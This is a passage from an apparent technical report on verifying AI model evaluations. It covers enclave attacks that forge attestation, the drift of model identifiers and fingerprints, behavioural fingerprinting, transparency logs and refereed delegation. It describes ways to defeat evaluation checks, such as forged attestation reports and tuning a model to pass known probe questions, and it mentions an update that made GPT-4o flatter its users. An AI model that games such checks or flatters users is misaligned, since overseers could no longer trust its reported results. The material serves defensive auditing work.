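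Both memory attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built the one for Battering RAM. Intel and AMD had added a start-up check after an earlier attack by the same team. The Battering RAM board evades this check by relaying signals normally while the machine starts. The researchers say they can later turn it malicious "with just a flip of a switch" (The Hacker News, 2025). The board then redirects memory addresses to give the attacker access to protected data.

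The researchers used this access to take the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation and to forge attestation reports on fully updated AMD machines, according to their conference abstract, reposted by cysecstream (2026). KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace. An evaluator therefore could not count on a later inspection to reveal it.

TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company, came a month later. Their interposer only reads memory traffic, but it works with newer memory and so against the latest server chips. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. A news report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

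Researchers stole the attestation key of an Intel machine that had every security update, which let them sign a report for any software. In one demonstration, they ran the user interface of an AI chat service without an enclave, and it still passed Nvidia's attestation checks. They forged the processor's report and presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, so they did not have to break the GPU.

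Forged attestation reports are a bigger danger to model weights than direct eavesdropping. The TEE.fail equipment can observe only one memory channel at a time, and the machines have at least 16. The researchers used it to steal small keys, but copying hundreds of gigabytes of weights that way would be far harder. A GPU also keeps its working memory inside the chip package, where it is difficult to tap. An attacker with a forged report, however, doesn't need to read protected memory. The provider checks the report, finds the hashes it expected, and sends its weights to an unprotected machine. The attacker can get the evaluator's questions in the same way, and can then return any score.

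The team extracted a signing key from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. These chips have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing even the encrypted contents of memory. Asad and colleagues describe this feature as closing the leak, which is true for an attacker who controls only the software but not for one with a probe on the memory.

In describing the Cambridge audit protocol, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that full memory encryption would deny physical attackers access to data in use. Because of the two attacks, that no longer holds for the Intel and AMD products the researchers named as alternatives to Amazon's hardware. The attacks did not target Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which the Cambridge prototype used, so they don't show whether that system is safe.

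### "Out of scope"

AMD said it planned no fix for Battering RAM or TEE.fail because both attacks fell outside what SEV-SNP promises to resist (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025; *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel gave the same reason for not listing Battering RAM as a vulnerability, and noted that it had published this limit in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer TEE.fail attack, which affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6.

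The companies are right that they never promised protection against someone with a probe on the memory. Asad and colleagues, who work at the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, go further, saying the attacks confirm that excluding such attacks was the right limit. This view is reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a reputable cloud company, but it does little to reassure an evaluator whose main worry is the machine's owner.

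Vendors sometimes act on attacks that they consider out of scope. AMD did so in December 2025, when it released fixes for another attack that needs physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Intel says that an optional setting on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors gives extra protection against attacks that redirect memory addresses, as Battering RAM does. It doesn't claim that the setting stops an attacker who only observes memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update cannot change the memory encryption on existing chips, so they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

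### The stolen root seed

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked AMD's Milan processors without touching the hardware. They needed administrator control of the machine and the ability to replace its firmware. A cloud company has both, and SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers against such an attacker. Using a cloud company whose buildings it trusts might therefore protect an evaluator from the earlier attacks, but not from this one.

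Researchers regularly find software flaws in enclaves, and manufacturers can fix most of them with an update. An evaluator can then refuse to trust machines with old firmware, but this protects the evaluator only if those machines cannot falsely report that they have been updated.

AMD tried to ensure this by giving each version its own signing key. Every chip contains a secret root seed, s, and versions are numbered from 0 to 255. In slightly simplified form, the secret for version v comes from hashing the seed 255 − v times:

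secret(v) = H^(255 − v)(s)

The secret for version 10 is the seed hashed 245 times, and the secret for version 11 is the seed hashed 244 times. Anyone who has the secret for version 11 can hash it once more to get the one for version 10. Going from version 10 to version 11 would mean reversing a hash, which nobody can do in practice. So an attacker who uses a flaw in version 10 to steal its secret can't use that secret to sign as version 11.

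The root seed must stay secret because anyone who has it can calculate the key for every version. Shen and Qin reverted to old firmware, exploited a flaw that AMD had announced in 2021, and then used a gap in the chip's defences to extract the seed. Other researchers had extracted such keys in 2021 by disturbing a processor's power supply, but that generally required opening the machine. Shen and Qin's method can work through a server's remote management tools.

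With the seed, an attacker can forge a valid report that a machine runs the latest firmware when it actually runs a flawed or malicious version, so the evaluator's usual precaution of rejecting old versions fails. An evaluator that believes the forged report will hand over its questions, though the theft does not directly expose the memory of enclaves already running on other machines.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first stage of the attack as a legacy problem that firmware has prevented since 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the extraction of the seed, AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attacker first had to exploit the older flaw.

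This answer helps a server's owner more than an evaluator. Current firmware blocks the first stage, so an honest owner should be safe if they keep the machine updated and stop intruders from changing its firmware. But a dishonest owner can install the old firmware, extract the seed and sign reports that name the new firmware. The evaluator can't tell these reports from honest ones. It can protect itself by refusing all Milan processors, since Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on that generation, but they did not show that later generations are safe.

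### When one side owns the machine

Asad and colleagues point out that users of SEV-SNP distrust the cloud company as the operator of the hypervisor but trust it as the owner of the building. Usually this makes sense, because a cloud company has little interest in a customer's data and would lose a lot of business if anyone caught it attaching probes to its own servers.

A cloud provider has more to gain from breaking attestation if it also developed the model under test, as Google had in the 2026 pilot. A provider that owns the machines already controls the operating system, so it would need only the equipment and a few minutes in its own data centre to carry out TEE.fail. There is no sign that Google did this, and one set of benchmark questions would hardly be worth the risk to its cloud business. The temptation would be greater if a regulator's decision on a flagship model depended on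 the score.

Moving the test to the evaluator's own machines only reverses the problem, because the evaluator could then steal the weights. A cloud company with no stake in the result is a better choice, but the weights may be valuable enough to tempt the company or one of its staff. An employee who takes a bribe cares less about damage to the company's reputation than its directors would. Researchers at KU Leuven also mention maintenance workers and government surveillance as possible routes to a server.

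An enclave on the provider's premises still helps protect the questions from outside hackers and carelessness. But if a regulator suspects the provider itself of cheating, a signed report from the provider's own machine isn't much better than the provider's word.

### Proving where a machine is

An ordinary attestation report identifies the chip and the software but doesn't show whose building the chip is in. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding that information. Many servers contain a second security chip, called a TPM, which also records hashes of software as the machine starts. Under the proposed scheme, the cloud company issues certificates for the TPMs in its data centres. The evaluator then requires two signed reports, one traceable to the processor's manufacturer and one to the cloud company.

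The two reports have to match. Both contain hashes of the same start-up software, and both include the evaluator's random number. If a provider ran the enclave in its own office and fetched the TPM report from a machine it had rented in the cloud, the scheme should reveal the mismatch.

The strength of the proof depends on how the evaluator rents the machine. A customer who rents a whole physical server can get evidence from the TPM about all the software beneath the enclave, and the processor's report includes a hash of the TPM's key. With an ordinary rented virtual machine, the cloud company supplies the TPM as software, so the customer has to rely more on the company's honesty. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker. Their prototype uses Intel TDX on Google Cloud. AMD's reports do not yet include all the measurements the scheme needs.

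Under this scheme, the evaluator must trust the cloud company to guard its buildings, issue honest certificates, and erase sensitive keys when a machine leaves. The evaluator must also trust that nobody tampered with a machine before it arrived. The scheme helps when the provider and the cloud company are separate, because the provider alone can no longer run the test on hardware it has rigged. If they are the same company, as in Google's pilot, the certificate shows only that the machine is in a building controlled by the company the evaluator is worried about.

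Stolen keys are another weakness. The security analysis assumes that attackers cannot forge the processor's signature, but TEE.fail showed that they can. A thief would still need a matching report from a TPM in the cloud, which makes the fraud harder, but the analysis does not rule it out.

A list of approved processors would make a key stolen from a chip in someone's garage useless, because that chip would not be on the list. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept reports only from specific chips that they know to be in secure places, and several blockchain projects are adopting lists or location checks. Intel says that the owners of machines can show which ones they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Users would also have to trust whoever inspects the buildings and maintains the list, and a chip whose key was stolen before it was listed would still pass every check.

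### Testing on three vendors' hardware

Running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware also reduces dependence on any one of them. Schnabl and colleagues note that relying parties could then choose which attestation to believe. The regulator in the running example could be stricter and accept a result only if every attestation agreed. But Schnabl and colleagues also note that every enclave holds the weights and the questions, so a single broken one can leak them.

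Suppose that each vendor's enclave has an independent 5% chance of being broken during the test, and that a break lets the attacker both forge that enclave's result and read its secrets. The 5% is invented, since nobody has measured the real figure. With three vendors, a forger must break all three enclaves, which has a 0.05³ chance of happening, or about 0.01%. The chance that at least one enclave leaks is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

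| Vendors that must agree | Forged result accepted | Secrets leaked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Adding a second vendor cuts the risk of forgery by 4.75 percentage points and raises the risk of a leak by the same amount, so it is worthwhile if a forged result would do more harm than a leak. A third vendor cuts the risk of forgery by only another 0.24 points but raises the risk of a leak by 4.5, so it is worthwhile only if a forged result would do at least 19 times as much harm as a leak.

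The regulator and the provider will probably disagree about whether a false score or a leak is worse. A false score could keep a dangerous model on sale, which the regulator most wants to avoid. A leak would mostly hurt the provider, which cannot make its weights secret again. The evaluator is somewhere in between, since it can write new questions after a leak, with some effort.

In practice, it may be hard to find three vendors. Amazon's enclaves could not use a GPU in the Cambridge experiment, and Rezabek and colleagues knew of no standard hardware on sale with the equivalent protection from Arm, another chip designer. For a large model, that leaves Intel and AMD, both probably used with an Nvidia GPU. An attack on one vendor's hardware may also work on another's, as TEE.fail did on Intel's and AMD's. If one company houses all the machines, a dishonest technician there could attack them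 all.

The evaluator can limit its losses by sending a different third of its questions to each machine. Breaking one machine would then expose only a third of the questions, but the regulator could no longer expect identical scores and would have to judge whether the differences were due to chance. The provider cannot split its weights this way, because each machine needs the complete model to answer any question.

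## Tying a test result to the model in use

Even when the hardware is sound, a signed report describes only one machine during one test. The enclave shuts down when the test ends, and customers then use the model on other machines, often months later. Usually only the model's name connects the system they use to the one that was tested. If the evaluator in the running example tested the model in March, a regulator who relies on the score in June needs to know whether that name still refers to the same system.

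### One name, many systems

Besides its weights, a hosted model includes the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt), misuse filters, and settings that control word selection. The provider runs all of this on a changing pool of machines. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that providers update these parts on their own schedules, often without changing the model's public name.

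In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still held. Regulators had a similar problem after reports in December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as the fix.

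Providers can also miss changes in their own services. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that took the company weeks to detect and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Such changes also predate chatbots, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) cites a 2022 study that found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning services it tested.

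### Referential stability

Ristea and Mavroudis call the missing property referential stability. An identifier has this property if it refers to the same system in every situation where people will rely on it.

In symbols, let i be an identifier, such as a model's name, and let C be a set of circumstances, such as a range of dates, countries and types of account. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that someone reaches by using i in circumstance c, with ⊥ standing for no configuration at all. Then:

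stable(r, i, C) holds if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C.

A safety claim is "bound" if its identifier i is stable over all of C and leads to a model, that is, r(i) ≠ ⊥. Without the second condition, an identifier that never led to any model would count as stable.

Suppose C contains the evaluator's test in March and a hospital's query in June. If the provider replaced a filter in May, the test reached configuration A and the query reached configuration B, so the claim is unbound. The claim may still be true of A, but the hospital cannot reach A.

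In Git, a system for tracking versions of code, a branch name points to a new version after every change. A tag is supposed to keep pointing to the same version, though someone can move it. A commit hash always identifies the same version, because Git computes it from the content. An ordinary model name works like a branch name. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is closer to a tag, since it stays fixed only if the provider keeps its promise.

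Ristea and Mavroudis call an identifier unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, but this definition sets no threshold for how much a system must change. A new graphics driver might alter a few words of output, while a new filter might affect whether the model helps someone build a weapon. Evaluators and regulators would have to agree on which changes invalidate a test result.

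### 69,600 fingerprints from OpenAI

Some providers supply more than a model name. OpenAI's older API returned a short code called a system fingerprint with each answer, and OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the underlying system had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis considered the fingerprint the most detailed identifier available from any provider and tested whether it was stable.

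Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. In each measurement they sent the same prompt 100 times from the same account and location, with the same settings, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
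| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Each of the four dated names should refer to one fixed version. But even the most stable one returned 37 different codes in two months, and its most common code appeared with fewer than one in five answers.

The codes still carry some information about the model. The undated name, gpt-4o, shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the undated name pointed to that version. The May and November 2024 versions shared no codes with any other name.

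The study shows that a regulator can't use the code to confirm that a model is unchanged. It counted codes and did not compare answers, so it doesn't show that the models behaved differently from day to day. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, and moving identical weights to another group of servers may change it. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated, and its newer API leaves it out.

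### Attested serving

A hash of the model can replace the name if the machine that serves customers can prove which model it is running. The Cambridge audit protocol has a final stage that does this. Schnabl and colleagues describe it in roughly these steps:

1. A new enclave downloads the signed audit statement from a public log and includes it in its own attestation.
2. The provider loads its encrypted model. The enclave hashes the model and stops if the hash differs from the one in the audit statement.
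3. The customer checks the attestation and sends an encrypted prompt.
4. The enclave returns the answer with a signed statement that ties together the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

If the provider changes the weights in May, the enclave will not load them under the March audit. The customer can also keep the signed statements. If an audited model gives a dangerous answer, the customer can use them to show the regulator that this model produced it and that the audit missed the problem.

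The statement covers only what the enclave measures. If the provider keeps its system prompt and filters on an ordinary server in front of the enclave, it can change them without changing any hash. For the statement to cover the prompt and filters, they would have to run inside the enclave too, but then every small update would produce a new hash, and providers update often.

To handle frequent updates, Sun and Evans (2026) suggest in *Composable Attestation* producing separate proofs for the hardware, operating environment, weights and software libraries, then combining them into one. A provider that updates a library would renew only the proof for the libraries. A regulator could then see that the weights are still the ones the evaluator tested, although someone would have to judge whether the new library matters.

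The greatest obstacle is that the provider has to cooperate by moving its service onto protected machines. Ristea and Mavroudis write that the key management this would require does not yet exist for AI systems. They add that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole process, and stolen hardware keys would let a provider forge the signed statements. A provider could also run a few attested machines for customers who check and ordinary ones for everyone else. To prevent that, a regulator could require a signed statement with every answer and check compliance from ordinary accounts.

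### From training to deployment

A regulator may also want to know how the provider made the tested model, such as whether it was trained on a forbidden dataset. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), compression, evaluation and use. For each operation, an enclave hashes the inputs, runs the operation on a protected GPU, hashes the outputs and signs the result.

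The regulator could link these statements by comparing the model hashes in them. The training statement contains the hash of the finished model, the evaluation statement lists the same hash as its input, and the statement sent with a customer's answer includes it too. If the provider fine-tuned the model after the test, the hash sent with the answer would not match the other two.

Training data often doesn't fit in protected memory. The Pile, a well-known dataset, takes up more than 800 gigabytes. Training software therefore reads records from an ordinary disk, where someone could alter a record before the software reads it. The software reads the records in random order, and an ordinary hash of the whole stream would depend on that order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a hash that they can update one record at a time and that comes out the same in any order.

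Their prototype ran on an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 and added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. But training a leading model takes many thousands of GPUs, and Trask and colleagues say that even a protected cluster has yet to be built. The design also does not defend against physical attacks, so it offers little protection against a provider that tampers with its own machines.

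*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes the same kind of check between governments. One country could test another's model in an enclave and confirm that the same code and weights were present in training or deployment. The paper warns that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The later attacks on memory needed only cheap equipment, which suggests that attackers with fewer resources are also a threat.

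### Behavioural fingerprinting

Anyone who can buy access to a model can record how it tends to answer certain questions and check later whether it still answers them that way. Such a record is a behavioural fingerprint, and neither making nor checking it requires the provider's help.

Resellers sell access to other companies' models and can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use fingerprints to check for this. They ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. When asked for a random number, for example, one model may often answer 7 and another 42. The researchers ask the reseller five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 answers per question from a trusted source, usually the official service.

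For each question, a statistical test gives a p-value: the probability of a difference at least this large if both services had the same habits. A substitute model might differ on only one of the five questions, and a simple average could hide that. Miao and colleagues therefore combine the five values, p₁ to p₅, in two steps:

T = (1/5) × the sum of tan[π(½ − pⱼ)] over the five questions

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

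If four questions give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the average of 0.40 hides the low result, but the combined value is about 0.005. The method flags a reseller when the combined value is 0.05 or lower.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, test whether one service's answers have drifted over time from a saved baseline. Chauvin and colleagues test for such drift with far fewer questions. They search for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to come first in the model's answer. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the weights can make it favor one of them.

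| | Miao and colleagues | Leshin and colleagues | Chauvin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per check | 250 | 800 | 15 |
| Changes tested | Full replacement by one of 15 other models | New model, version, software, compression or temperature | Fine-tuning, deleted weights and added noise in small open models |
| Result | Over 99.5% correct verdicts for each of four claimed models | Caught each change at the next check, except a small temperature change, which took 18 | Scored a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one about 90% of the time |
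| Cost | $0.003 to $0.048 per check | Not given | About $2.20 for a year of hourly checks |

### False alarms and evasion

A regulator also needs to know how often an honest provider would fail such a test. Miao and colleagues set their threshold to allow false alarms in about 5% of checks. The actual rate is unclear from their figure of 99.5%, because only one of the 16 services behind each average was honest. Even if the test caught every substitute, the honest service could have failed up to 8% of its checks (0.5% × 16). At a rate of 5%, an honest provider checked daily would trigger about 18 false alarms a year. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce this to about one, if the checks were independent.

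Short tests are also noisy. If an unchanged model is evenly split between two words, three answers will all match 25% of the time (2 × (½)³), and the model will seem to have shifted toward one word. Chauvin and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging over five prompts. When they monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days, they counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

They found eight. The changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts models, confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. Customers would have learned little about the second model from an evaluation of the first.

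Other alarms are accurate but may not matter for safety. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. They had also compared several hosts of the model Kimi K2 in November. The service run by the model's developer, Moonshot, was completely stable, while nearly every check of another host, DeepInfra, detected a change.

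Miao and colleagues tried up to 26 changes of settings on each of four models without replacing the model itself. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the checks, but some of the other models often failed. After larger changes, such as a new persona, GPT-6 Sol failed every check. These failures are false alarms if the regulator wants to know whether the weights are the same, but they are correct if it wants to know whether the whole configuration is the one the evaluator tested.

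Tests that identify models can have the opposite weakness of missing small changes. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, a tool called LLMmap can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that some such methods deliberately ignore small changes. Such a tool could correctly show that a service is still running GPT-4o but miss an update that made the model flatter its users.

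The company under test can also cheat. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a reseller could recognise their questions and send only those to the genuine model. A provider could also tune a new version to give the old answers to known questions. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no test of this kind can catch a provider that has optimised against it.

One proposal is to divide the questions into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that changes over time. The tester would send the private questions from varied accounts and locations so that they look like ordinary traffic. If the public answers stay the same while the private ones change, the provider has probably adapted to the public questions. Outsiders can't repeat the private check, though, so they would have to trust whoever runs it.

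Checking the provider itself also requires a different baseline. When an evaluator checks a reseller, the official service supplies the trusted answers, but here the official service is the one being checked. The evaluator could instead collect the baseline during its own test. For the four models in the cost estimate, the 5,000 answers would cost less than a dollar each time. The evaluator would need to use the same settings as the public service, or the later comparison would fail because of the settings rather than a change of model.

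Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for high-stakes regulatory decisions and fingerprinting for continuous monitoring. This division seems sensible, because a provider with a reason to hide a change can evade fingerprinting. But fingerprinting takes fewer resources, can start without anyone's permission, and should catch many of the careless or unannounced changes that now go unnoticed.

### How a transparency log works

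Both methods need a record that nobody can change undetected. If a provider could replace the March audit statement with a new one, the customer's enclave would check the model against the wrong hash. A transparency log makes such changes detectable by arranging its entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree.

For example, a log might hold four evaluation reports, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each report to get a, b, c and d, then joins a and b and hashes the pair to get ab, and does the same with c and d to get cd. The operator hashes ab and cd together to get the root, abcd, then signs and publishes it. If someone changes one word of report C, then c, cd and the root all change.

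An inclusion proof shows that a particular report is in the log. For report C, the operator supplies two hashes, d and ab. The reader hashes C to get c, combines it with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the signed root. The reader doesn't need to see the other reports. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 2²⁰ entries (about a million) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

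A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the log grows from four reports to eight, and a regulator has kept the old root, abcd. The operator supplies one hash, efgh, which covers the four new reports. The regulator combines abcd with efgh and compares the result with the new signed root. If they match, the first four reports are unchanged and in the same order. Proofs for logs of other sizes may need a few more hashes.

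This works only if the regulator has kept the old root. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), a proposal for logging the tools that AI systems use, likewise states that its protection depends on someone preserving and exporting the roots. An operator that holds the only copies could rebuild the whole tree and sign a new history.

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs. It might show the regulator one that contains a report of a serious flaw and show customers one that omits the report. Both logs would pass every inclusion and consistency check because each is a valid tree, so someone would have to compare the two roots to discover the fraud.

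Independent witnesses can make that comparison routine. Each witness keeps the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. Suppose readers accept a root only if two of three witnesses have signed it. To maintain two versions of the log, the operator would need two signatures on each, so at least one witness would have to sign both, and an honest witness would refuse. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a log of AI decisions without witnesses or any other way to compare roots, so it claims only that the log provides local evidence.

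### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

The largest system of this kind was developed partly in response to a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Browsers use the certificates that such companies sign to check that they have reached the genuine website. In July 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Attackers then used that certificate to intercept connections from around 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran.

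DigiNotar discovered the intrusion that month and cancelled the false certificates it found. But it missed the one for Google and did not tell the public. Chrome had a built-in list of valid keys for Google's sites, and in late August it showed a warning to an Iranian user, who exposed the attack. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

Google had no practical way to find the certificate sooner, because authorities did not have to publish what they issued. Later that year two Google engineers, Ben Laurie and Adam Langley, proposed that authorities record every certificate in public logs. Their design became Certificate Transparency, first published as an experimental internet specification in 2013. Chrome has required it for new certificates since 2018, and *Right to History* (2026) reports that it now protects billions of certificates.

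Under this system, a certificate authority submits each certificate to a log and receives a signed promise that the certificate will soon appear there. Some browsers reject certificates that lack these promises. Website owners, or services they hire, watch the logs for certificates they did not request. In 2015, Google used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that Symantec staff had issued during testing.

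Certificate Transparency would not have stopped the intruder from breaking into DigiNotar or signing false certificates. It also doesn't cancel a false certificate once someone finds it. The website's owner has to notice the certificate in the logs and ask the authority or the browser makers to act, and an attack may succeed before then. A small website whose owner never looks at the logs gets much less protection than Google does.

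### A public log of AI evaluations

A log for AI evaluations would need entries at several points in a model's life:

- **When a test begins:** the evaluator's name, a hash of the model, a hash of the test and the date by which the evaluator will report.
- **When it ends:** the result, the access the evaluator had, and any right of the provider to edit or redact the report.
- **When the provider releases or updates the model:** separate hashes of the weights, system prompt and filters.
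- **When someone finds a mistake:** a correction or withdrawal that refers to the original entry.

The first entry matters because a log of finished reports can't show which reports are missing. If a provider blocks a bad report, the regulator can see an open entry past its deadline and ask why. If a provider has an outside evaluator test 27 versions and publishes only the best score, the log will contain 27 opening entries. Tests that the provider ran privately and nobody registered will not appear in the log.

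*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) gives a detailed example of a log entry for public agencies that use AI to help assess research proposals. An enclave signs a record that links the output to the time, the identity of the model and scoring rules, and hashes of both the original proposal and the cleaned-up version the model read. An auditor can then check that the agency used the scoring rules it had approved, even though the agency keeps those rules secret.

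Hashing a score doesn't hide it when there are only 1,001 possible scores, because anyone could hash them all and see which one matches the entry. To prevent this, the evaluator should add a long random number to the score before hashing it and reveal both when it publishes the result. Even then, the entries would show rivals how often a provider updates its model, which some providers may not want to disclose.

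Evaluators could watch the log for reports that someone else had published in their name, and providers could watch it for false claims about their models. Regulators could follow up on tests without results and compare the logged hashes with those from attested services. All of them could easily spot a forged signature or a missing report, but they usually couldn't spot a wrong score without repeating the test. A website owner, by contrast, can tell immediately whether a certificate for their site is genuine.

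Someone would also have to enforce the system, as browsers do for certificates, or a provider could leave out the tests that went badly. A regulator could refuse to accept results that aren't in the log, or a group of hospitals could agree to buy only models with complete entries.

A log can prove that someone made a claim by a certain time and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes this point about blockchains, another kind of append-only record, where an entry stating that a model gave a certain answer does little to establish that the answer is trustworthy. Similarly, Bicakci writes that attestation can show that the approved model and rules were in use, but not that the decision was a good one.

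For example, if an evaluator mistakenly records a safety score of 98 instead of 89, the log keeps the 98 and provides a valid inclusion proof for it. The permanent record makes the mistake harder to deny when someone finds it. But the evaluator can correct it only by adding a second entry, and the proof for the first remains valid. A hospital that checks only the proof the provider sends would still see a score of 98, so it also needs to search the log for later corrections.

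## Checking by several parties instead of one

A transparency log preserves a wrong score as reliably as a right one, so the regulator in the running example may want someone other than the original evaluator to check the score. If several parties check it, the regulator relies less on any one of them, but how many must be honest depends on what they are checking.

Suppose the evaluator reports that the model gave dangerous answers to 12 of 1,000 questions. Whether the model produced those 1,000 answers is a matter of fact, and anyone with the same model, questions and settings can check it by repeating the run. Careful experts may still disagree about whether each answer is dangerous and whether 12 dangerous answers should keep the model off the market, because these are matters of judgement. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is still young. Evaluators may therefore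 be unable to assess many important properties of AI systems even if engineers solve the problems of security and model identity.

### Two servers and a referee

A client can check a computation by having several parties run it and accepting the majority's result, which works if most of them are honest. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed that one honest party is enough under a method called refereed delegation. The client gives the same job to two or more servers and accepts the result if they all agree. If they disagree, a referee with far less computing power than the servers works out which server is wrong.

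A program runs as a series of steps, and each server can hash the contents of its memory after any step. Suppose a job has a million steps, and two servers agree on the starting point but not on the result. The referee asks both for their hash after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the servers diverged later; otherwise, they diverged earlier. The referee repeats this at the middle of the remaining range. Because 2²⁰ is just over a million, 20 rounds narrow the dispute to a single step where the servers agree on the input and disagree on the output. The referee then runs that step itself to see which server was wrong.

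An AI model's memory fills many gigabytes, so hashing it after every step would be slow. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) replaces the repeated halving with checkpoints. Each server saves its state at, say, 20 points during a training job and sends the referee all 20 hashes at once. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the servers' hashes differ, and the servers re-run only the stretch between it and the previous checkpoint, saving 20 more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until one training step is left. Each server re-runs less than 6% of the job in total.

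The referee then compares hashes of the individual operations within that step, such as a single matrix multiplication. If one server used the wrong operation or input, the referee can detect this from the hashes and the agreed description of the model. Otherwise the referee recomputes the disputed operation, which takes around a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

This depends on at least one server being honest. If both return the same false result, the referee has no dispute to settle, and if they return different false results, it will expose one and accept the other. Arun and colleagues add that the servers should be unlikely to collude or share a fault, as they might if they used the same data centre.

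Refereed delegation also does little to keep the model and the questions secret, because every server needs a copy of both. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar check between governments, in which a verifier re-runs part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. They acknowledge that such a data centre would be hard to arrange.

### Honest machines that disagree

The referee's method assumes that two honest servers always get identical results, but servers with different chips often don't. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each sum rounds down to 100. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101, because 100.8 rounds up. A GPU splits long sums among many parallel units, and different GPUs split them differently. The hashes of two honest servers may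 then differ, and the referee could accuse one of them of cheating.

Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. This leaves part of the chip idle. On an Nvidia A100, it made the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B take 98% longer to answer prompts and 126% longer to fine-tune. A checked run uses two servers, each taking about twice as long as usual, so it needs roughly four times the computing time of an ordinary run.

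That overhead might be acceptable for an important evaluation, but the library so far works only on a single GPU with 32-bit numbers. Providers spread their largest models over many GPUs and commonly use fewer bits to save memory. A regulator therefore can't yet use this method on the models it is probably most worried about.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can also prove that it ran a model correctly without involving a second server. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For an AI model, the statement is that a model with particular secret weights, given this question, produces this answer. The proof works roughly as follows:

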